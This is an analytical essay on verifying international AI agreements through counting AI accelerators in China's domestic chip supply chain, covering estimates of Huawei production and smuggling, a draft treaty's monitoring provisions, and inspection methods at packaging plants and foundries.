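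Teardowns provide some evidence about whether Huawei's 910C accelerators contain SMIC dies, but only for the accelerators that reach a laboratory. If a tenth of 910Cs contained SMIC dies and the rest contained TSMC dies, there would be a 59 percent chance that five randomly chosen samples all contained TSMC dies. The samples may not be random either, since Huawei could send different versions to different customers.

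Notebookcheck gives an expected output of 653,000 910Cs, almost the same as ChinaTalk's figure, but the two estimates may not be independent. Reports on Huawei tend to repeat figures from earlier reports, as a congressional letter did with SemiAnalysis's estimate of the wafers' value.

Among other Chinese designers, ChinaTalk credits Alibaba's chip unit with 470,000 accelerators, Baidu's with 200,000, Cambricon with 170,000 and Hygon with 160,000. It considers its estimate of Chinese production more reliable than its estimates of smuggling or overseas computing because it can draw on company reports and, for firms preparing to sell shares, prospectuses. Relying on these documents is a weakness for an inspector who suspects the companies, since a company that hid accelerators would also leave them out of its reports.

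ChinaTalk adds everything together in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 accelerator:

| Source of China's computing power | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled accelerators | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to computers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

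The total is about 2.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, started from the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models and reached nearly the same number. The two analysts compared results only after finishing. This is a useful check because hidden accelerators that companies use for ordinary AI services would raise the second estimate but not the first. But the first estimate ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the close agreement may be partly luck. A government could also keep hidden accelerators away from any service that outsiders can observe.

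An official Chinese speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article. There is little point in checking such a figure unless it specifies the type of arithmetic. An H100 performs about two petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and one in 16-bit, so the official figure could mean 0.8 million or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

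### Why forecasts for 2026 differ so much

Forecasts of Huawei's output depend increasingly on how much HBM China can make, because the foreign stockpile is running out. The effect of this assumption is easy to calculate for the 910C:

| Chinese HBM stacks made in a year | 910Cs with no packaging losses | 910Cs if 75% survive packaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250,000 | 187,500 |
| 7 million | 875,000 | 656,250 |

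Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between such figures. They have to guess how many wafers a memory maker such as CXMT will use for HBM instead of ordinary DRAM, how many stacks will work, and how many will go to Huawei's competitors. Several moderately optimistic guesses multiply into a very large difference. For example, doubling both the number of wafers and the yield quadruples the number of working stacks.

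Estimates also depend on which accelerators are counted. About half of the Ascend units that Epoch AI expects in 2026 probably do not use HBM, so an analyst who counts only units with HBM and one who counts every Ascend could differ by 750,000 units, even if they agree on what each factory produces.

### Two ways to count smuggled accelerators

Smugglers usually divert accelerators that the manufacturer has already declared, so investigators look for ones that left legal channels or turned up for sale in China.

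Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes a separate estimate from each kind of evidence. For diversion, it lists allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025 that total about 157,000 accelerators, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro indictment and the allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for 89 percent of that computing power.

The Megaspeed case came from comparing the company's chip imports with an inventory of its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Where the other 50,000 or so went cannot be determined from these figures, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China.

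Epoch AI adjusts the list for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found about 25 percent of diversion, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this guess. Epoch AI's median estimate from diversion is 530,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what one gets by accepting 130,000 as proven and dividing by 0.25. For the same evidence, a detection rate of 80 percent would give about 165,000, and a rate of 10 percent would give 1.3 million.

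The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of accelerators each one sells. Reporters can find and question these sellers because the sales are legal there and sellers want customers to find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25. For that year, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 accelerators. It also assumes that sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade, to account for buyers who arrange their own imports.

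| Epoch AI's estimates, in H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The combined estimate has a higher lower bound than either one alone. This extra confidence is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated.

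### Are the two estimates independent?

US prosecutors and reporters in China are independent sources in some respects. Prosecutors can use company records and messages, while the reporters talk to sellers and look at contracts. Nobody controls both kinds of evidence, and a Chinese seller has no obvious reason to make his figures agree with an American indictment.

Five cases appear on both of Epoch AI's lists, although they account for only about 3 percent of the computing power on the diversion list. A more important overlap may be between the indictment and a Financial Times report that sellers moved more than $1 billion of accelerators while a US ban on Nvidia's H20 was in force in 2025. Many of the accelerators were in Super Micro servers, and some may be the ones in the indictment, but Epoch AI says it cannot tell how many.

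Finding the same accelerators on both lists would not be a problem in itself. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations, by marking one group of animals and counting how many turn up in a second, independent catch. The same method can be applied roughly here. The resale list contains about 53,000 H100-equivalents with a definite number attached. If every alleged diversion was real and succeeded, and the lists were independent, the total would be

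282,000 ÷ share of the resale list that is also on the diversion list

The estimated total is 564,000 if half the computing power on the resale list also appears on the diversion list, and 1.1 million if a quarter does. The five shared cases alone make up 17 percent of the resale list, which would imply 1.6 million. But those cases are a poor test because the same news reports usually covered both the diversion and the sale, so they weren't discovered separately. If large schemes are more likely to appear on both lists, the formula underestimates the total.

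To use this method properly, investigators would need serial numbers from accelerators on sale in China and from the shipments in the indictments. Without them, investigators can only guess at the overlap, and therefore at the total.

Other published estimates add less support than their number suggests, because two of them build on the third. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 accelerators into China in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work. All three could therefore contain the same error about the number of accelerators a typical seller handles. The estimates can also change considerably with new evidence. News of the Super Micro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

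Both of Epoch AI's methods could miss a scheme in which a Chinese buyer sets up its own foreign company, orders accelerators through it and ships them directly to its own data centre. There would be no broker for a journalist to interview, and the scheme would enter the diversion list only if someone investigated the foreign company. A government has more resources than most buyers to arrange imports this way, so the two estimates may be least independent when the buyer is a government, which is the case that matters most to an arms control inspector.

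### How much could stay hidden

ChinaTalk's range for Chinese production gives a rough idea of how much output could go undeclared without outsiders detecting it. Suppose the Chinese government declared 904,000 H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's central estimate, but companies had made 1.1 million, the top of the range. An outsider with ChinaTalk's evidence would have no good reason to call the declaration false, even though it left out 196,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 255,000 910Cs, since ChinaTalk counts a 910C as about 0.77 of an H100.

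A declaration of 560,000, at the bottom of the range, would also fit the evidence. If the true figure was 1.1 million, the government would have hidden the equivalent of 700,000 910Cs. These amounts are far larger than the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier examples. If those were 910Cs, they would be less than 1 percent of ChinaTalk's central estimate.

Better data could narrow the range, and producing 700,000 accelerators would leave other traces, such as electricity use and new data centres. But the range already reflects the work of analysts who follow the industry closely, and it does not account for a government trying to mislead them. Most of the companies behind these figures had commercial reasons to publicise their sales.

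The Sophgo case was also detected partly because Huawei sold its accelerators, so TechInsights could get one and take it apart. If a government kept undeclared accelerators in guarded data centres, outside laboratories might never get a sample.

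## Design proposals: what could replace independent stages

Several proposed international agreements on AI would start counting accelerators in the factories, before a government could hide them. The arguments that this is feasible mostly concern the supply chain through Taiwan and South Korea, where no single government controls every stage. Counting would be harder if one government controlled the whole chain.

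### A treaty that stops unmonitored plants

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put the United States and China on an executive council, with a technical body beneath it. Under Article VI, the technical body would monitor the fabrication of logic dies and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly, and track each new accelerator until it was installed in a declared data centre. The article covers plants that could make AI chips as well as those that already do. If the technical body could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the body declared that acceptable monitoring was in place.

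In a single-state chain, this rule shifts the burden of proof. China would have to accept monitoring that satisfied the technical body or close the plants, without the body having to show that Huawei's suppliers had falsified their counts.

Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could block a declaration that the monitoring at a Chinese plant is good enough, but once that declaration is made, China could presumably block a finding that the monitoring is no longer adequate. Inspectors therefore have the most leverage before a plant reopens, and they should settle then where their instruments will go and which containers they may open.

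The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. Its notes argue that monitoring is feasible because so few companies make advanced logic, HBM and extreme ultraviolet machines, and they mention China's "emerging domestic supply chain" only as a caveat. A small number of plants is easier to inspect, whoever owns them, but the notes do not explain what would replace foreign suppliers' records once a country no longer needs those suppliers.

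The notes suggest banning all production of AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. Inspectors would still have to check that the plants had closed or were making something else. This is easier than verifying a chip count, because any accelerator that leaves a closed line is a violation, while a discrepancy in a count could be attributed to scrap or stock.

The treaty would also have each country submit a register of its large chip clusters and update it every 90 days. According to the notes, this may not be enough if a country undermines its own domestic search for chips, so intelligence and short-notice inspections are meant to fill the gap.

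### Where other plans rely on independence

Scher and Thiergart list several ways to monitor chip production. Companies could document every transfer and storage of components. Inspectors could also visit the plants, install cameras, interview employees, audit inventories and check that each plant has the capacity it claims.

Company documents are useful only if the companies are independent of the suspect. Scher and Thiergart warn that in cloud computing, a single actor may coordinate what look like many separate customers. A government may likewise coordinate a foundry, a memory maker and a packager under its control. Plant inspections do not depend on the companies being independent. Scher and Thiergart think countries could set up inspections in less than a year, but they assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low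 confidence in most of their estimates.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Six would track chip production and three would inspect chip plants, but only two would do both. A plan that tracks chips without inspecting the plants usually has to start from the number of chips the manufacturer reports.

The paper also shows how far outsiders can trace chips without a treaty. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners. It has located far fewer chips, since the data centres it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total.

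*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and treats this as a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit applies only to chips counted at production. If a single-state supply chain produced 200,000 accelerators and left them out of every record, they would also be missing from the count of 20.2 million. The paper acknowledges that it does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

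### Adding one inspected stage

In the earlier example, the packaging plant makes 120,000 accelerators and declares 100,000. The government has ordered the foundry and the memory maker to adjust their records, so all three sets agree. If inspectors count everything that leaves the packaging plant, they will find 120,000 accelerators, 20,000 more than declared, regardless of what the records show.

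The government's best response is to package those 20,000 somewhere else. The next table shows what inspectors would find at each stage if they compared their own count with the declared figure, leaving aside scrap and stock:

| Where the hidden accelerators are made | Accelerators counted at packaging | Dies counted at the foundry | Stacks counted at the memory maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared packaging plant | 20,000 too many | 40,000 too many | 160,000 too many |
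| Undeclared packaging line with parts from declared plants | Agrees | 40,000 too many | 160,000 too many |
| Undeclared packaging line and undeclared foundry | Agrees | Agrees | 160,000 too many |
| Undeclared plants at all three stages | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

The gaps would probably be larger in practice, because a new packaging line tends to waste more parts. If only 75 percent of packages worked, as industry sources estimated for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the secret line would use about 53,000 dies and 213,000 stacks to make 20,000 accelerators.

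A government could claim that the extra dies were in storage or had gone into another product. Inspectors could test this claim by sealing containers of dies at the foundry and opening them at the packaging plant. If 240,000 dies left the foundry and 200,000 arrived, the government would have to show inspectors the other 40,000. This is still reconciliation, but the inspectors collect both figures themselves, so it no longer matters who owns the plants.

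They would also need an inventory of parts on the day they arrived, since a country could build many accelerators from stockpiled parts like Huawei's foreign HBM.

### Which stage to count first

Packaging has the fewest objects to count. In the example, each accelerator contains ten dies and stacks but leaves the plant as one package, and inspectors do not have to estimate a yield. If China makes the 1.5 million Ascend units that analysts expect in 2026, its packaging plants will ship about 4,100 a day.

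Advanced packaging also has few uses besides AI chips, at least outside China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 percent of TSMC-style advanced packaging and of HBM (by value) in 2025. They took only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic, because the same plants also make phone processors and many other chips. If a tenth of these companies' accelerators went missing, they would account for about 9 percent of packaging output but only 1.2 percent of logic output. The shares are approximate because Epoch AI inferred them from sales, inventories and estimated yields, but the difference between them is too large for this to matter much.

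Epoch AI's comparison leaves out Chinese designers, and the pattern may not hold for them. The earlier estimate of SMIC's 7-nanometre output in early 2025 was 320,000 good dies a month, or 3.8 million a year. The 1.5 million Ascend units would use 39 percent of this output if each took one such die, and 78 percent if each took two. SMIC has probably expanded since then, but accelerators may still use a much larger share of advanced logic in China than elsewhere.

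This makes the foundry a better place to count in China than in Taiwan, provided that inspectors count dies that have passed testing. Counting wafers would be much less informative, because inspectors would have to estimate the yield. SMIC's estimated 240,000 wafers a year can hold 19.2 million dies, so an error of one percentage point in the yield would change the estimate of working dies by 192,000, almost five times the number in the example.

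HBM is a weaker starting point in China because many of the newest Ascend units probably do not use it. It is also unclear how much of China's advanced packaging is used for accelerators, since companies such as JCET package many other chips.

Inspectors of a Chinese chain should therefore begin by counting accelerators as they leave the packaging plants, and add a count of tested logic dies as soon as possible. The packaging count is simpler, but it would miss accelerators packaged on a secret line. Evading the die count would take a secret foundry, which is much harder to build. *How to Catch a GPU* considers covert plants for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of their size and complexity. For Nvidia's chain, HBM would be a good second item to count, because almost any secret packaging line would need it and few other products use it.

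### Inspectors at the gate

The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles let Soviet and American inspectors monitor the gates of each other's former missile plants. According to the draft treaty, they could weigh and sometimes X-ray any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but could not enter the plant.

Chip inspectors would have to examine much smaller loads, because an accelerator fits in one hand. A packaging plant could also ship accelerators in crates labelled as phone chips. Suppose 1,000 crates with that label leave in a year and 20 of them contain 1,000 accelerators each. Inspectors who opened 108 of the 1,000 crates at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20.

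They would also need control over failed packages. The draft treaty already treats broken AI chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and it forbids salvaging their components without permission. If the same rules applied inside packaging plants, a plant that reported 5,000 failures would have to hand over 5,000 packages. Inspectors could test some of them to check that they had failed.

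The host government would still control the building. It could add a hidden exit or a concealed production line, so inspectors would need to check the floor plan and visit during construction. It could also try to bribe the inspectors or tamper with their cameras. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but remote video as only moderately effective, partly because AI can generate a fake video feed.

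### Other outside anchors

Inspectors could use several other kinds of evidence in a single-state chain. None is a full substitute for a count at the plant:

| Evidence | What it measures | Who could alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors' count | Output of one stage | The host, by evading or corrupting inspectors | Undeclared plants and earlier production |
| Random samples | Whether listed chips are where they should be | Whoever writes the list | Chips never listed |
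| Foreign equipment and material sales | The most a plant could make | Foreign suppliers, their governments and smugglers | Actual output and domestic substitutes |
| One stage abroad | Parts sent to or from the host | The foreign plant and its government | Stockpiles, smuggling and domestic production |
| Employees and intelligence | What people know or reveal | The host, through threats and secrecy; informers who lie | Plots by a small, loyal group |

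Random sampling works best after inspectors have counted the accelerators at the gate and recorded their ID numbers. Inspectors can then sample from their own list to check whether any accelerators have disappeared since. Avellar and Grunewald suggest ordering owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner who has sold the chips cannot do. They rate this measure as highly effective.

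Records of foreign equipment sales could show that a plant is larger than its owner admits. Under the draft treaty, both the United States and China would have to approve any transfer of machines for making AI chips, which would create a record that neither could easily change alone. But if a plant's machines could package 150,000 accelerators a year, this record would not reveal that the plant had declared 100,000 and made 120,000.

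Materials are even less useful. The 40,000 hidden dies would use 2,500 wafers at SMIC's estimated yield of 20 percent, or about 1 percent of its yearly 7-nanometre output. Records of photoresist purchases are unlikely to reveal such a small difference. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Interposers would be more informative, because each accelerator uses one, but a Chinese plant could make those too.

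A country could agree to leave one stage abroad. For example, it could buy all its HBM from South Korea, where its government could not change the sales records. If China sent its dies abroad for packaging, however, it could still keep 40,000 of them for a secret line at home. Buying all its dies abroad would leave it none to keep unless it smuggled them in or reopened its own foundries. This arrangement would work only if China gave up the stage that is hardest to rebuild in secret, and it has spent heavily to avoid that kind of dependence. The foreign supplier could also cut China off in a dispute, as US export controls already have.

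### Getting the truth from employees

A government that monitors its citizens' phones and computers could block an employee's message to the inspectors or find out who sent it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes regularly sending relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same time, so the government could not identify an informer by how long they stayed. The inspectors could offer asylum or money to anyone who exposed a violation.

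Employees would also see the declarations about their own work, so more of them could recognise a false one. In the earlier example, a secret shared by 20 people had a 2 percent chance of leaking. If 300 technicians who knew the packaging line's true output also saw the declared figure, the chance would rise to about 27 percent. If the private visits also made each person ten times as likely to talk, it would rise to 96 percent.

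These figures again depend on people deciding independently, but a government could threaten the technicians' families or choose only loyal employees for the secret work. The paper acknowledges that, with enough secrecy and loyalty, every accomplice might lie successfully. Interviews may still help, because people who have to invent answers can contradict one another.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the host's permission, but other countries have a harder time checking that evidence, and an agency may have its own reasons to accuse a rival. A satellite photograph or an intercepted order for packaging machines would be most useful as grounds for an inspection.

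### Finding an undeclared packaging line

Scher and Thiergart think that building a whole chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult, and that whistleblowers might be enough to expose one. But a diverter who takes dies and memory from declared plants needs to build only the last stage, packaging. The packaging line could be installed in an ordinary packaging plant, where deliveries of silicon, trained technicians and clean rooms would attract little attention. Inspectors should therefore have access to every plant that could do advanced packaging, not only those declared as packaging accelerators.

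The best clue would be missing dies or memory stacks that inspectors had counted at other plants. In the example, they would know that 40,000 dies had left the foundry without reaching the declared packager. They could then check where the foundry's trucks went, which companies had bought bonding machines, and where experienced packaging engineers had moved. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring people with specialised skills in chip production, although this would seriously intrude on their lives.

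Satellite images can reveal a new building, as they did near Shenzhen, more easily than what happens inside it. They might not show an extra production line inside an existing plant at all.

Investigators could also look for the data centres that use the hidden accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 Nvidia H100s need about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 20,000 similar accelerators in one place would need about 20 megawatts. In a test the paper cites, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four that were smaller. A government could divide the accelerators among 20 sites of about one megawatt each, whose cooling equipment would resemble a hotel's or a hospital's. The paper also warns that deliberate concealment could hide much larger sites.

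An investigation may produce only suggestive evidence, such as 3,000 missing dies and an unexplained delivery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a series of increasingly severe responses: asking for an explanation, investigating the particular plant, demanding more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases pausing the use of the country's AI chips. Inspectors could add a step before such a pause by asking the suspected plant to stop production until the missing dies are found.

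### Cost, reciprocity and sovereignty

Resident inspectors would cost little compared with the value of the accelerators they monitor. The draft treaty implies a price of about $31,000 for an H100, so 100,000 of them cost $3.1 billion. A team of 50 inspectors at $300,000 each a year would cost $15 million a year, or about 0.5 percent of that. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate advanced AI chips. Similar teams at 20 plants would cost $300 million a year, less than the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the whole US export control agency for 2027. Inspecting packaging and memory plants would add to the cost, as would delays to production.

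Companies would object that inspectors could learn their secrets. A count of good and failed packages reveals the packaging yield, which a competitor would like to know. Inspectors could keep the detailed figures at the plant and report only whether the balance closed.

China has a further reason to refuse, because a full list of Huawei's suppliers would help the United States decide which companies to sanction next. An agreement would probably need a promise not to use inspection records for export controls, and China might not believe the promise. The United States would similarly worry about showing Chinese inspectors how much advanced hardware it could produce.

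China would also want inspections of the plants that supply its rival, most of which are in Taiwan. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. The draft treaty cites the precedent of the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international team could count accelerators at TSMC under a similar arrangement, although China would have to trust the team.

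The sovereignty objection is harder to answer. The draft treaty notes that the US government keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. Those inspectors work for the companies' own government, whereas chip inspectors would work for foreigners who suspected that government of cheating. The draft would allow lighter physical access at data centres a country considers sensitive. If the annex extended this exception to chip plants, a government could use it to keep inspectors away from the gate they most needed to watch.

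The main incentive for a country to accept inspections is that it could continue making AI chips and buying the machines to make them. Other countries could refuse to sell machines, parts or materials to a country that kept inspectors out. China still depends on these imports, but less each year, so this threat will weaken if negotiations take a long time.
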